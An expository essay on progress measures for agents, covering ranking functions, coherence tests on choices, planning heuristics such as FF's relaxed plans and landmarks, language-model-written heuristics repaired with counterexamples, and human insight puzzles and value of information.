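Computer scientists now call such a quantity a ranking function. In *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) discuss a loop that runs while x is positive, subtracting y from x and then adding 1 to y. The obvious quantity to track is x, but it doesn't always fall. Starting from x = 5 and y = −3, x goes through 5, 8, 10, 11, 11, 10, 8, 5, 1 and −4, so a test based only on x would reject the first four steps. No formula of the form ax + by + c works for this loop, but a two-phase measure does. Progress means that −y falls while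 y is zero or negative, and that x falls once y is positive. The researchers had a language model propose ranking functions and a separate program verify them, which produced proven ranking functions for 333 of 358 test programs.

A program that involves no chance and always stops must have a ranking function, because the number of remaining steps serves as one. This is not true of programs that make random choices. *Sound and Complete Proof Rules for Probabilistic Termination* (2024) points out that some of them are certain to stop even though no measure falls by a fixed average amount at each step. For example, an agent that flips a fair coin at each step, moving one unit closer to its goal on heads and one unit further away on tails, will reach the goal with probability 1, but the average number of steps is infinite. If a measure fell by a fixed average amount at each step, that number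 would be finite, so no such measure exists. Failing to find such a measure therefore leaves open whether an agent will reach its goal, although finding one would prove that it will.

### Checking choices without knowing the goal

All these measures depend on the goal, because a state is alive only relative to a goal. But an observer sometimes doesn't know an agent's goal, or doesn't trust the stated one, and can see only the agent's local choices. In *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, John Wentworth (2024), a researcher on the theory of agents, considers what those choices can reveal. Wentworth calls a set of stored values coherent if neighbouring entries are related as they should be, so that together they produce something useful on a large scale.

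Wentworth's main example is a game. The player holds a whole number from 0 to 99 and has ten turns to change it, and only the final number earns a score. On each turn the player chooses one of four operations:

- double the number if it is divisible by 5, and otherwise leave it alone
- add 2
- subtract 1
- halve the number if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add 1

An operation that would leave the range does nothing. The value V(n, t) is the best final score that a player can still get when holding n at time t. At the end it equals the score of the final number, and before that

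V(n, t) = the largest V(n′, t + 1) over the numbers n′ that one operation can produce.

From 23, the four operations lead to 23, 25, 22 and 70. If a player's table gives 90 for the number 23 at time 5, but 60, 75, 40 and 80 for those four numbers at time 6, at least one of the five entries is wrong. An observer can tell this without seeing the rest of the table or knowing the scores. If every entry satisfies the equation and the last row matches the scores, the whole table is correct. A player who always moves to the highest next value then gets the best possible result without further planning, although filling in the table was itself a form of planning.

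The scores appear only in the last row. Changing them changes the values in the table but not the equation that links the rows, because that equation depends only on which numbers lead to which. The local constraints are therefore a property of the environment. If a player's values violate them, the player isn't maximising any score for the final number.

An agent may not store values at all, so Wentworth also applies the idea to bare choices. Suppose that at time 1 an agent gives up a cookie for a carrot when it could have kept the cookie. If it had started with the carrot, it would have exchanged it for a pizza, and if it had started with the pizza, it would have exchanged it for a cookie. Suppose also that it picks at random whenever two options are equally good, so that a consistent choice reveals a strict preference. The values at time 2 must then satisfy

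V(cookie) > V(pizza) > V(carrot) > V(cookie),

which is impossible. If the agent may settle ties however it likes, the only way out is for all three to have the same value, so the agent has no preference among them. With enough such cycles, everything has the same value and the agent is pursuing nothing. A falling progress measure rules out loops for the same reason, since no number can be lower than itself.

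The three choices contradict each other only if they all concern the same moment. If an agent holds each item in turn during one attempt and ends with the cookie it wanted, it may just be passing the time until the deadline.

In a passage reprinted in *Agency and Coherence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes someone who trades five apples for an item, the item for two oranges, and the oranges for four apples, ending the cycle one apple short. Yudkowsky argues that training that removes such losses one at a time can give an agent a consistent overall direction even though no part of it enforces that direction. But removing them takes time. A comment under the same essay compares a flawless agent with one that errs on 1% of its steps and takes 1% less time on each. The second agent is more likely than not to get through 68 steps without an error, and so finish first. On a short task, checking every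 step may lose more time than the mistakes it prevents.

### Any behaviour maximises something

Wentworth's result applies only to scores for the final state. If a score can depend on the whole history, any behaviour maximises some score, such as one that gives 1 to the history that actually occurs and 0 to all others. Even a rock lying still maximises a score in this sense. Because of this triviality problem, the claim that "the agent maximises some utility function" is uninformative unless we restrict what the function can depend on.

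Scores for individual steps cause the same problem. A reply under Wentworth's essay shows that rewarding each step by the amount the value falls makes any table of values correct. For example, the agent with the cookie would be consistent if it enjoyed swapping.

Describing states in too much detail can also make the test uninformative. Another comment describes environments in which no state recurs and only one path leads to each state. Every fixed policy is coherent there, because one can score each final state by how rarely the path to it departs from the policy, which makes following the policy always best. This applies to a language model if its state is the entire text so far, because each new word creates a new state. To find a cycle, an observer has to describe the state in less detail, for example by where the mug is and whether it is hot. The observer has to keep the details that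 matter and leave out the rest, but the equation doesn't show which ones matter.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, raises a more substantive objection to judging agents by final outcomes alone. In a comment on *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, he argues that an agent can be something other than a coherent pursuer of a distant goal or something like a rock. He gives the example of Bob, who wants to get out of debt eventually but also wants to act with honour and integrity along the way. If Bob refuses to steal a thousand dollars and then works a week for five hundred, a test based only on his final bank balance would count the refusal as a mistake. But Bob is not confused, and a designer would usually want an agent more like him. The test can accommodate such an agent if the designer first removes the actions the agent is unwilling to take and then checks for coherence among the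 rest. This is safer than allowing arbitrary scores for conduct, which would bring back the triviality problem.

Wentworth's argument also leaves out chance and approximation. Wentworth expects, but does not prove, that an agent whose choices are far from coherent will be far from maximising any final score. Real agents make random errors, so one inconsistent choice is weak evidence that an agent has no goal.

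### Some goal or the assigned goal

Even a perfect coherence test would show only that an agent's choices fit some final goal. Suppose an agent in the household always goes back and forth between the table and the microwave, while the mug stays cold and the agent could wait at any point. Its choices form a cycle of two, so an observer who doesn't know its assignment could still suspect that it is pacing. An agent that takes every mug straight to the sink and leaves it there shows no such cycle and has a consistent goal, but that goal is not the one it was given.

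To run the test on a mission, someone must first fill in the last row of the table of values, which scores the final states. For the mug mission, a final state scores 1 if a hot mug is on the table and 0 otherwise. The equation then determines the value of every earlier state. With four actions left, going to the microwave keeps the value at 1 and going to the sink lowers it to 0, so the test rejects the agent's first step towards the sink.

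## Building a measure without solving the whole planning problem

Computing the exact value of every state is itself a form of planning, so a designer who wants to avoid that work needs a progress measure that is easier to compute, preferably one that is certain to lead the agent to the goal. No known method can quickly find such a measure for every task, or even quickly check a proposed one. Designers can still find measures that work for one family of tasks, or measures that need only an occasional short search.

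### Checking a measure is as hard as planning

A measure guarantees arrival at the goal if it is descending and dead-end avoiding. Helmert, Sievers and colleagues (2022), in *On the Complexity of Heuristic Synthesis for Satisficing Classical Planning*, prove that checking whether a measure meets these two conditions is PSPACE-complete. Deciding whether a task has a plan at all is also PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description. The complete problems are the hardest in the class, because a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Nobody knows such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

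The proof shows that a program that could check measures could also be used to determine whether a task has a plan. Suppose a task doesn't start at its goal and the measure gives every state the value 0. If the task has no plan, no state is alive, so nothing can violate either condition and the measure passes. If the task has a plan, the starting state is alive but has no successor with a value below 0, so the measure fails.

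This proof relies on the fact that every measure passes when the task is impossible. Helmert and colleagues then required the task to be solvable as well, and the problem remained PSPACE-complete, even for tasks in which the agent never has more than one available action. Their second proof describes a program's run as a planning task, where each action is one step of the computation and the goal is for the program to halt. They add a large counter that falls by one at every step and use it as the measure. The counter falls in the same way, until it runs out, even if the program will never halt, so checking the measure amounts to predicting whether the program halts.

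The difficulty comes from deciding which states are alive. Helmert and colleagues consider three conditions that avoid this question and still guarantee arrival in a solvable task:

- Every state short of the goal has a successor with a lower value. No task with dead ends can meet this condition.
- The measure may exclude states by giving them an infinite value. The starting state must have a finite value, and every finite state short of the goal must have a successor with a lower value.
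- The same rule applies, but a separate function decides which states to exclude.

Checking any of these is coNP-complete, which computer scientists believe to be easier. A single bad state refutes the measure, and anyone given that state can confirm it quickly by computing the measure there and at the state's successors. Finding a bad state can still take a long time. Finding a measure that passes is harder still, because it means searching for one with no bad states.

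### Why simple measures are often enough

These results describe the worst case among all possible tasks, including tasks that encode arbitrary computations. Moving objects around a house is rarely that difficult. Seipp and colleagues quantify this difficulty with a task's correlation complexity, which is the number of facts that a weighted sum, like those described earlier, has to consider together to be descending and dead-end avoiding. They analysed four standard planning domains, each a family of tasks with the same kinds of actions but different objects, starting states and goals. The correlation complexity was 2 in all four.

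In one of these domains, Gripper, a robot with two grippers moves balls from room A to room B. The measure adds 8 for each ball in room A, 4 for each ball in a gripper, and 1 if the robot is in room B. It subtracts 2 for each ball the robot holds while in room B. With three balls, the shortest plan takes the measure through 24, 20, 16, 13, 11, 9, 8, 4, 3 and 1. The robot has to cross between the rooms in both directions, and every crossing in this plan lowers the measure. Going to room B with g balls changes it by 1 − 2g, and returning empty-handed lowers it by 1.

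A second domain, Spanner, has dead ends. An agent walks along a one-way corridor to a gate, where it must tighten nuts. The corridor contains as many spanners as there are nuts, and each spanner works only once, so an agent that leaves one behind can never finish. When the agent walks to the next location, Seipp and colleagues' measure changes by S − s − 1, where S is the number of spanners that lay at earlier locations and s is the number the agent carries. The change is negative only if s is at least S, so walking on fails the test until the agent has picked up every spanner so far.

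Some tasks need larger combinations, and Dold and Helmert (2024) show in *Higher-Dimensional Potential Heuristics* that the size needed has no upper limit. One cause they identify is having to make and later undo a preparation that itself involves making and undoing a smaller one. Suppose an agent has to fetch a ladder from a storeroom, take a mug from a high shelf and put the ladder back, locking the storeroom after each visit. Whether unlocking the storeroom is progress depends on where the ladder is and whether the agent has the mug, so the measure has to score those two facts together with whether the storeroom is locked.

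A condition that is easier to check can require a more complicated measure. Sonderegger (2025), in *Correlation Complexity Under Variant Descending and Dead-End Avoiding Heuristics*, studied Blocksworld, the domain of rearranging stacks of blocks. Under the original conditions, a measure for this domain needs only pairs of facts, but one that has to exclude states by giving them infinite values needs combinations of three. If a separate function excludes those states, pairs are enough again.

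Low correlation complexity shows that a good measure exists, but not how to find its weights. A single search can find weights for a whole domain. The Gripper weights, for example, work for any number of balls, so they only have to be found once. This reuse can justify far more effort than any single task would.

### Plans in which nothing is ever undone

A program that has no measure made for its domain can derive one from the descriptions of the actions. The easiest to compute is the number of unmet goals, which fails on the cold mug in the ways described earlier. *The FF Planning System* (Hoffmann and Nebel, 2001) describes FF, a planner that used a better measure and outperformed every other fully automatic planner at a competition in 2000.

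An action's description lists the facts it requires, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. FF ignores the last list, so a fact that becomes true stays true. It then finds a plan for this simplified task, called a relaxed plan, and uses the number of actions in it as the measure. To find the plan, FF starts with the facts that hold now and repeatedly adds every fact that some possible action could make true, until all the goals appear. It then works backwards, choosing an action for each goal and for each fact those actions require. Since no action can make a fact false, FF never has to revise a choice, and the time needed grows only polynomially with the size of the task. It doesn't always find the shortest relaxed plan, because finding the shortest one is hard.

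An earlier planner, HSP, also ignored what actions undo, but it estimated how many actions each goal needed separately and added the results. If two goals each needed one action of their own plus a shared preparatory action, HSP counted the shared action twice and got four actions instead of three. FF counts it once because it builds an actual plan for both goals together.

The table applies the measure to the mug.

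| Situation | Unmet goals | Relaxed plan length | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start: at the table, cold mug in hand | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| After going to the microwave | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| After heating | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| After returning | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After placing the hot mug | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instead, after placing the cold mug at the start | 1 | 3 | 5 |

At the start, the relaxed plan is to go to the microwave, heat the mug and place it on the table. It has no return trip because, in the simplified task, the agent is still at the table after walking away. Once the agent really is at the microwave, the relaxed plan must include the return, so its length stays at 3. This measure improves on counting goals because it doesn't reward putting down the cold mug, but it doesn't reward the necessary trip to the microwave either. A test that required every step to lower the measure would leave the agent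 stuck at the start.

### A short search when no single step helps

FF handles this with enforced hill-climbing. From the current state, it examines all states one action away, then all states two actions away, and so on, until it finds one with a lower value. It commits to the whole sequence of actions that leads there, then repeats the search from the new state. If a single action lowers the value, the search ends after one step, and the method works like an ordinary step test. In the mug task, FF must first look two actions ahead to find that going to the microwave and heating the mug lowers the value to 2. Each of the remaining two actions lowers it by itself.

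Hoffmann and Nebel prove that this method always finds a plan if the task has no dead ends and the measure is a whole number that is zero only at the goal. This holds even for a very poor measure, because the goal has a lower value than any other state and the search can continue until it finds it. In that case, the search may visit most of the task's states. FF was fast because, in the standard test domains, a better state was usually only a few actions away.

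Seipp and colleagues describe the need for a more complex measure and the need for more search as two sides of the same problem. They discuss an earlier method by Hubie Chen and Omer Giménez that resembles enforced hill-climbing with a count of unmet goals. The method is fast if the agent can always satisfy one more goal, without undoing any already met, by passing only through states that differ from the current one in a few respects. It fails in the spanner corridor because the quickest way to tighten one nut is to take a single spanner to the gate and leave the rest behind.

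Enforced hill-climbing can also enter dead ends, because it never takes back a choice. When it fails, FF discards the attempt and starts over with a search that can return to earlier states. A planner can start over because it has not acted yet, but an agent that has already broken the mug can't. Checking beforehand that a task has no dead ends is also PSPACE-complete. It is much easier to check whether every action has an inverse, which is enough to rule out dead ends under some further restrictions. Many of the standard test tasks pass this check.

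### Facts that every plan must pass through

A landmark is a fact, or a combination of facts, that must hold at some point in every plan for the task. The mug task starts with four landmarks still to be reached: the agent is at the microwave holding the mug, the mug is hot, the agent is back at the table holding the hot mug, and the hot mug is on the table. The count falls to 3 if the agent goes to the microwave but stays at 4 if the agent puts down the cold mug, so a test based on this count gets both actions right.

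This works only because the landmarks include combinations of facts. If the list contained only the single facts "at the microwave", "mug hot" and "mug on the table", putting down the cold mug would again count as progress. Finding all the landmarks of a task is as hard as planning in general, because a fact is a landmark only if every plan must make it true at some point. Programs that extract landmarks therefore find only some of them, and may get their order wrong.

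Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2019), in *Using Sub-Optimal Plan Detection to Identify Commitment Abandonment in Discrete Environments*, used landmarks to detect that an agent had stopped pursuing a goal it had promised another agent to achieve. Their program sees every action and knows the goal, but not the agent's plan. It flags an action as wasted only if both of the following hold:

- The estimated distance to the goal rose. The estimate can come from relaxed plans or another standard measure.
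- The landmarks did not predict the action. The program predicts actions that require a landmark that already holds, and actions that would reach a landmark one step away.

The program classifies a goal as abandoned if flagged actions exceed a chosen share of all observed actions, or if the agent destroys a fact that no action can restore. In one example, a plane committed to delivering two boxes made a needless round trip, wasting two of its nine actions. The tolerance was 30%, or 2.7 of the nine actions, so the program still classified the plane as committed.

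Requiring both signs reduced false alarms. In Driver-Log, a delivery domain, only 47.2% of the actions flagged by FF's distance estimate alone were wasted. Adding the landmark condition raised this to 100%, and the program still caught 94.4% of the wasted actions. In Satellite, where satellites have to photograph targets, the extra condition excluded too many wasted actions, and the share caught fell from 66.7% to 46.6%.

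The program then had to recognise abandoned goals in eight domains, with ten cases per domain at each of three tolerances. With zero tolerance, it made no mistakes in five domains. At the two looser settings, it raised no false alarms in any domain, but it missed 40% of the abandoned goals in Satellite and in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Zero tolerance can cause false alarms when an agent wastes a few steps. In another example, a truck made two wasted drives before heading for the right destination, and the program classified its delivery as abandoned. The tolerance sets how patient the observer is, and it needs to be higher for an agent that is pursuing two goals at once.

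### Measures written by language models

Writing a good measure for a domain has usually required an expert. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp had language models write the measures instead. They gave a model a description of the domain, two example tasks and sample measures for two other domains, and asked for a Python function. They collected 25 functions per domain, tried each on training tasks and kept the one with which the planner solved the most. With measures written by DeepSeek R1, the most successful model, the planner solved 373 of 720 test tasks, compared with 243 using FF's measure. All the experiments cost about $7 in total. A faulty function could slow the planner down or make it fail, but it could not produce an invalid plan, because the planner worked out the result of each action.

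A score doesn't show why a model's function failed. In the repair loop described earlier, from May 2026, Pereira and colleagues replaced the score with a check for directness. Deciding whether a direct measure exists for a single task is as hard as deciding whether the task has a plan, so they looked for one function per domain and spread the work over all its tasks. The checker follows every step that lowers the measure in a training task and stops at the first state that violates directness. It then gives the model that state, its value and the values of all its successors, along with the model's earlier attempts. If the state has no possible actions, the feedback includes a recommendation to give it an infinite value.

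The loop ends when a function passes on all the training tasks, or after ten repairs. The checker spends at most 30 seconds on each task and counts the task as passed if it finds no counterexample in that time, so passing is not a proof.

The researchers ran the loop three times on each of ten domains from a 2023 planning competition. Every run produced a function that passed, taking 3.4 attempts on average, whereas the earlier method always generated 25 functions. Checking the functions took an average of 10.75 minutes per domain, compared with 206.25 hours of processor time for the earlier method. Most of this saving came from rejecting a bad function at its first counterexample instead of running it on every task.

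The table shows how many of the 900 test tasks were solved. Numbers that are not whole are averages over three runs. The second column is for an agent that only takes steps that lower the measure, and the third is for a search that can return to any state it has seen.

| How the measure was obtained | Improving steps only | Search with backtracking |
|---|---|---|
| FF's relaxed plans | 30 | 298 |
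| Best of 25 functions | 430 | 573 |
| Repair loop with scores as feedback | 412.3 | 572.7 |
| Repair loop with counterexamples | 623.3 | not reported |

For the third row, the loop told the model only which task its function had failed to solve and how much searching it had done. This version did no better than picking the best of 25, so the improvement came from the counterexamples, not from repeated attempts. The functions repaired with counterexamples solved more tasks without backtracking than the other measures solved with backtracking.

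The repairs in Satellite fixed a problem like the one with the mug. A satellite has to calibrate an instrument before taking a picture, which can mean turning away from the target. The model's first function estimated the work for each picture separately and ignored this order. The final version treated each satellite's remaining work as a sequence of switching on, calibrating, turning and photographing, so that each necessary step lowered the measure.

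The counterexample method was not the best in every domain. In Blocksworld it solved an average of 77.3 of the 90 tasks, while the best of 25 functions solved all 90 without backtracking. It also trailed slightly in Satellite, Spanner and Rovers (a planetary exploration domain).

Sokoban and Floortile were the hardest. In Sokoban, the agent can push boxes but not pull them, so a box pushed into the wrong corner is stuck for good. In Floortile, robots paint a floor and can't step on painted tiles, so they can block their own way. The loop needed an average of 9 functions for Sokoban and 8.3 for Floortile, and the resulting functions solved only 30 and 40.7 of the 90 test tasks, respectively. That was still better than the best of 25 functions, which solved none in either domain without backtracking.

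The failures in Sokoban, like nearly all the others, came from reaching the time limit of five minutes per task. This is unsurprising because Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which means there is probably no fast method for solving it. If so, a measure that is direct on every solvable Sokoban task must sometimes be slow to compute or lead the agent on a very long route, since otherwise following it would solve Sokoban quickly.

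All ten domains came with exact descriptions of their actions, which the checker used to list the successors of any state. An agent on a live website has no such description, so a checker could examine only the states the agent had visited.

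## Making room for detours and for steps that only gather information

Where nobody can check a progress measure in advance, as on a live website, an agent has to rely on a rough one. If every step must improve this measure, the agent will reject some necessary steps because they look like detours. Other steps only gather information the agent needs. They leave the physical situation unchanged, so a measure based only on that situation won't count them as progress.

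### Three blocks and two conditions

The standard example in planning research is the Sussman anomaly, named after the computer scientist Gerald Sussman, whose 1970s program HACKER could not find the shortest solution. Block C sits on block A, and A and B are on the table. The goal has two conditions, that A is on B and that B is on C. The agent moves one block at a time and can't move a block with another on top of it.

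The shortest plan takes three moves: C to the table, B onto C, A onto B. An agent that takes the quickest route to one condition before considering the other needs five moves, whichever condition it starts with. If it starts with "A on B", it moves C to the table and A onto B, then has to take A off again to free B. If it starts with "B on C", it meets that condition in one move, but this buries A under two blocks, so it has to lift B off again.

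The shortest plan also achieves "B on C" first, but before that it clears A, which only prepares for the other condition. The agent has to interleave its work on the two conditions.

Only three first moves are possible:

| First move | Conditions met afterwards (0 before) | True distance afterwards (3 before) |
|---|---|---|
| C to the table | 0 | 2 |
| B onto C | 1 | 4 |
| C onto B | 0 | 3 |

A test that requires each move to raise the count accepts only putting B on C, the one move that takes the agent further from its goal. The only legal move after that is to take B off again. That lowers the count, so the test rejects it and the agent is stuck.

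A better measure, the length of the relaxed plan that FF uses, solves this problem. That plan ignores whatever actions undo, and it has three actions at the start. Moving C to the table shortens it to two, while the other two moves leave it at three. But the same measure did not count the trip to the microwave as progress, so switching measures may only move the problem to a different task.

### How people judge their own moves

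People seem to apply a step test to themselves when they solve puzzles. Chronicle, MacGregor and Ormerod (2003), in *What makes an insight problem?*, describe a model that they had introduced in 2001. In this model, a person looks for a move that meets a criterion of satisfactory progress:

required progress = work remaining / moves remaining

Their main case was the nine-dot problem. Nine dots form a three-by-three square, and the task is to cross out all of them with four straight lines without lifting the pen. The lines have to extend outside the square. Ormerod, Rusconi and colleagues say in *Modelling insight* that fewer than 5% of people solve it.

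The table follows a typical attempt that stays inside the square.

| Line | Dots left / lines left | Dots required | Dots crossed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the top row | 9/4 | 2.25 | 3 |
| Down the right column | 6/3 | 2 | 2 |
| Back along the bottom row | 4/2 | 2 | 2 |
| From the bottom-left corner | 2/1 | 2 | 1 |

The first three lines pass, but the fourth fails because the two remaining dots are the centre and its left neighbour, and no line from the bottom-left corner crosses both. Even then, nothing about the first line looks suspicious. Many other routes inside the square also pass until late.

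The criterion would have accepted the solution. One solution extends the top row beyond the square, and its four lines cross out three, two, two and two new dots, so every line passes. But lines that stay inside the square also pass, so people have no reason to look for lines that extend beyond it.

Two of the 2001 experiments tested a surprising consequence of this. The researchers drew the first line for participants, either inside the square or extending outside it. More people solved the problem when the line stayed inside, even though a line going outside should have been a useful hint. According to Ormerod and colleagues, the inside line makes people fail the criterion sooner. If the given line is a diagonal between two corners, the second line can still cross out two dots, but no third line inside the square can cross out more than one. People therefore find out one line earlier that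 they need a different approach.

A computer version of the model reproduced this difference and solved the ordinary problem in fewer than 5% of its trials. This shows that the proposed mechanism is enough to produce the pattern, though the researchers had to hand-code the initial description of the problem.

In the model, people take detours only after direct moves have failed. When no move meets the criterion, they relax it and try moves that gain less. If one of those moves allows more progress later than earlier attempts did, they keep the state it led to as a "promising state" and return to it.

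### Coins, and a puzzle in which progress has to be given back

In the six-coin problem, the criterion wrongly rejects the correct first move. The task is to turn two offset rows of three coins into a ring in three moves. Each move slides one coin, without disturbing the rest, to a place where it touches exactly two others. Four coins are already in position, so the criterion requires (6 − 4)/3 = 0.67 more coins per move, which in practice means one. Not counting mirror images, there are 12 possible first moves. Two of them put a fifth coin on the ring, but both trap a coin that has to move later. The correct first move leaves the number of coins in position at four.

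Six of the 19 people whose attempts Chronicle and colleagues could analyse found the ring within ten minutes. The model predicts that once the tempting moves have failed, people choose among the nine moves that keep four coins on the ring, one of which is correct. Of the 177 first moves, 11.3% were correct, which is close to the predicted one in nine but weak evidence, since random moves would be correct 8.3% of the time. The second moves are stronger evidence. After a correct first move, the model predicts that 33% of second moves will be correct, compared with 4.3% for random choice. People got 6 of 20 (30%) right, and 9 of 25 (36%) in a later experiment.

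That later experiment gave 48 people five minutes for each of two puzzles. Ten solved the six-coin problem, none of them on the first attempt. The ten-coin problem, which is to turn a triangle of coins upside down in three moves, has about eleven times as many legal sequences, but 36 people solved it. Chronicle and colleagues had identified ten first moves that would look like progress in the ten-coin problem, and five of them were correct. In the six-coin problem, none of the moves that looked like progress were correct.

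Removing misleading moves can help. In the eight-coin problem, each coin has to end up touching exactly three others, which requires stacking. Ormerod, Chronicle and MacGregor (2002) found in *Dynamics and Constraints in Insight Problem Solving* that fewer people solved it when the starting layout offered moves that seemed to make progress but guaranteed failure.

People's idea of the goal also matters, because they derive their measure of progress from it. If the instructions for the six-coin problem say only that each coin must touch exactly two others, a ring and two separate groups of three are both solutions, but most people imagined a ring. When Chronicle and colleagues showed people a picture, 18 of 20 found the two groups, compared with only 3 of 11 without one.

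In the Hobbits and Orcs puzzle, the solver has to give back progress that was real. Three hobbits and three orcs have to cross a river in a boat that holds two and needs a rower. Orcs must never outnumber hobbits on a bank where there are any hobbits. The shortest solution takes 11 crossings, and the number of creatures on the far bank goes

2, 1, 3, 2, 4, 2, 4, 3, 5, 4, 6.

A strict test based on this number rejects all five return trips. Treating each round trip as one step removes most of the problem, because the number after each return is 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4. But the third round trip still gains nothing, because a hobbit and an orc both have to go back at the sixth crossing. The psychologist John Thomas reported in 1974 that people were slow and made many errors at this point.

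The only other legal move there is to send back the two hobbits who have just crossed. Both moves lower the number by two, so the measure scores the necessary retreat and a simple reversal the same. A rule against returning to earlier positions rules out only the reversal. This rule fits a proposal by Herbert Simon and Stephen Reed. As Chronicle and colleagues summarise it, people first balance the numbers of the two kinds on each bank, then move as many as possible across, and later avoid positions they have already visited.

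### The steps that nobody proposes

Other psychologists explain these failures with representational change theory, according to which perception and prior knowledge limit the moves a person considers. People see the nine dots as a square and keep their lines inside it. After repeated failures, they reach an impasse, which they can overcome only by seeing the problem in a new way.

In *The dynamics of search, impasse, and representational change provide a coherent explanation*, Öllinger, Jones and Knoblich tested this by giving 135 people ten minutes each to solve the nine-dot problem. One group got the ordinary version. A second group saw arrows in the dots showing the directions of the solution's lines, and a third also saw where three of the lines meet. The fourth group saw two faint extra dots outside the square, where the lines have to turn.

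Arrows pointing out of the square did little to get people to draw outside it. In the fourth group, 28 of 33 people drew outside it, nearly twice as many as in any other group. They still had to choose the right lines, however. Among people who drew at least one line outside the square, more than 90% of those with hints solved the problem, compared with half of those without. There are many more possible lines outside the square than inside it, and people without hints had little to help them choose. The hints revealed much of the answer, so the experiment doesn't show how people make this change unaided.

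Later work found a role for both explanations. In *The complementary roles of knowledge and strategy in insight problem-solving*, Ormerod and MacGregor (2020) asked people to correct false Roman-numeral equations made of matchsticks by moving one match. The hardest kind has a solution with two equals signs, such as II = II = II, which few people think of as an equation. When the numbers were small, 12% of people solved it. When a large numeral was obviously the source of the imbalance, 62% did. When the puzzle started with two equals signs and the solution had the ordinary form, 72% solved it with small numbers and 77% with a large numeral. Prior knowledge made the problem hard, and looking for the largest gain helped people solve it. But the match that offered the largest gain was also the correct one to move, which was not true of the six coins.

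The two explanations call for different repairs. A looser test will help if the measure rejects good steps, but an agent that never proposes a good step needs a new source of proposals.

### Moves that simplify a decision

Some steps are useful even if they make no physical progress toward the goal. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, studied players of Tetris, a video game in which the player slides and rotates falling pieces to fill rows. They called a move pragmatic if it was mainly meant to bring the piece closer to its place, and epistemic if it was mainly meant to make the player's thinking easier, faster or more reliable.

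In the clearest case, a player slid the piece to the nearest wall and then back to the intended column before dropping it, apparently to count the squares. Players did this before about 1% of drops, mostly when the piece was high up and its column was hard to judge by eye. Intermediate players dropped pieces from an average of 13 squares up, but from 19 after this manoeuvre.

Players also rotated pieces more often than the final placement required. Pressing the key could give a piece a quarter turn in 100 milliseconds. Kirsh and Maglio estimated from a pilot test of three players that imagining the same turn took 800 to 1,200 milliseconds. Players sometimes rotated a piece before all of it was visible, which exposed the hidden part early. They did this more often when the visible part could have belonged to several different pieces.

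A Tetris piece that goes to the wall and back ends up where it started, so any measure of its position shows no gain. Kirsh and Maglio therefore proposed including what the player knows in the definition of a state. The piece is in the same column, but the player now knows which column that is, so the state is different and can score higher.

This change makes a test harder to apply, because an observer can't see what a player knows. Destefano, Lindstedt and Gray (2011), in *Use of Complementary Actions Decreases with Expertise*, analysed 173 games by 59 players. They noted that a player who moves a piece right and then left may be checking its column, correcting a slip, or switching to a better place. Under all but their most lenient definitions, they found almost no epistemic moves, and the best players made few under any definition. Kirsh and Maglio had seen such moves as a mark of skill.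 The disagreement is partly about what to count, since Destefano and colleagues excluded early rotations and used a version of the game that showed each whole piece from the start.

### When looking first is the best step

Decision theory provides a way to score a step that only gathers information. Ronald Howard set out the standard calculation in 1966. Let U(a) be the expected result of action a given what the agent believes now, and U(a | o) the expected result after it has observed o. The value of the information is

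VOI = Σ P(o) · max U(a | o) − max U(a),

where the sum covers every possible observation and each maximum is over the available actions. This is how much better the agent expects to do if it looks before choosing. Looking is worthwhile if the VOI exceeds its cost.

Suppose an agent holds its only mug in front of two identical heaters. One works, and the other shatters mugs. The agent believes that the left one works with probability 0.6. A hot mug is worth 1, a broken one is worth 0, and reading the service label first subtracts 0.05. If the agent heats the mug right away, its best choice is the left heater, which has an expected value of 0.6. If the label is always correct, reading it first guarantees a hot mug, so the value of information (VOI) is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Subtracting 0.05 for the reading leaves 0.95, so the agent should read the label first. Yet reading leaves the mug cold and the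 remaining physical route just as long, so it would fail a test based on either the condition count or the physical distance.

The gain depends on whether the answer could change what the agent does. If the label is right 80% of the time, an agent that follows it succeeds with probability 0.8, and the VOI is 0.2. If the label is right only 60% of the time, the VOI is zero, because even a label favouring the right-hand heater would only make the two heaters equally likely to work, and the agent could do no better than use the left one.

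Judging each reading separately can still cause a false rejection. Suppose two independent labels are each right 60% of the time, and each reading carries a penalty of 0.01. Reading the first label alone has no value. But if the agent reads both and switches when both point to the right-hand heater, its overall chance of success rises from 0.6 to 0.648. That gain exceeds the total penalty of 0.02, but a test that requires an immediate gain would reject the first reading.

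### Four ways to loosen the test

The first remedy is longer lookahead. In the blocks problem, comparing the positions after exactly two moves is enough. Moving C to the table can lead to a count of 1, while putting B onto C forces the agent to lift B off again and return to 0. But a test that looks ahead afresh at every step can let an agent wait forever. If the test accepts any step that leaves an improvement within two moves, an agent that could improve its position now may wait instead, because the improvement will still be available on the next move. The test can then accept another wait for the same reason. FF's enforced hill-climbing avoids this by committing to the whole sequence it finds. Longer lookahead also makes the computation grow exponentially, as in full planning.

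Another remedy is to list subgoals in order and accept steps that achieve the next one. For the blocks, the list would be "C on the table", "B on C" and "A on B". This works, but whoever wrote the list has already done most of the planning. Small differences in wording also matter. If the first subgoal were "nothing on A", the test would accept moving C onto B, which clears A but still leaves the agent three moves from its goal. The list can also become outdated, in which case the test will accept work toward a subgoal the agent no longer needs.

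A designer who can't supply such a list can allow a limited number of steps that don't improve the measure. In the river crossing, the number on the far bank first reaches four at the fifth crossing and five at the ninth, so an allowance of three crossings without a new best is enough. The test should compare each state with the best so far, so that losing a point and regaining it doesn't count as progress. The number can reach a new best at most six times, so the agent will finish or use up its allowance within 6 × (3 + 1) = 24 crossings. Up to 13 of those would be wasted, and one could be irreversible, so the allowance is safe only for steps the agent can undo.

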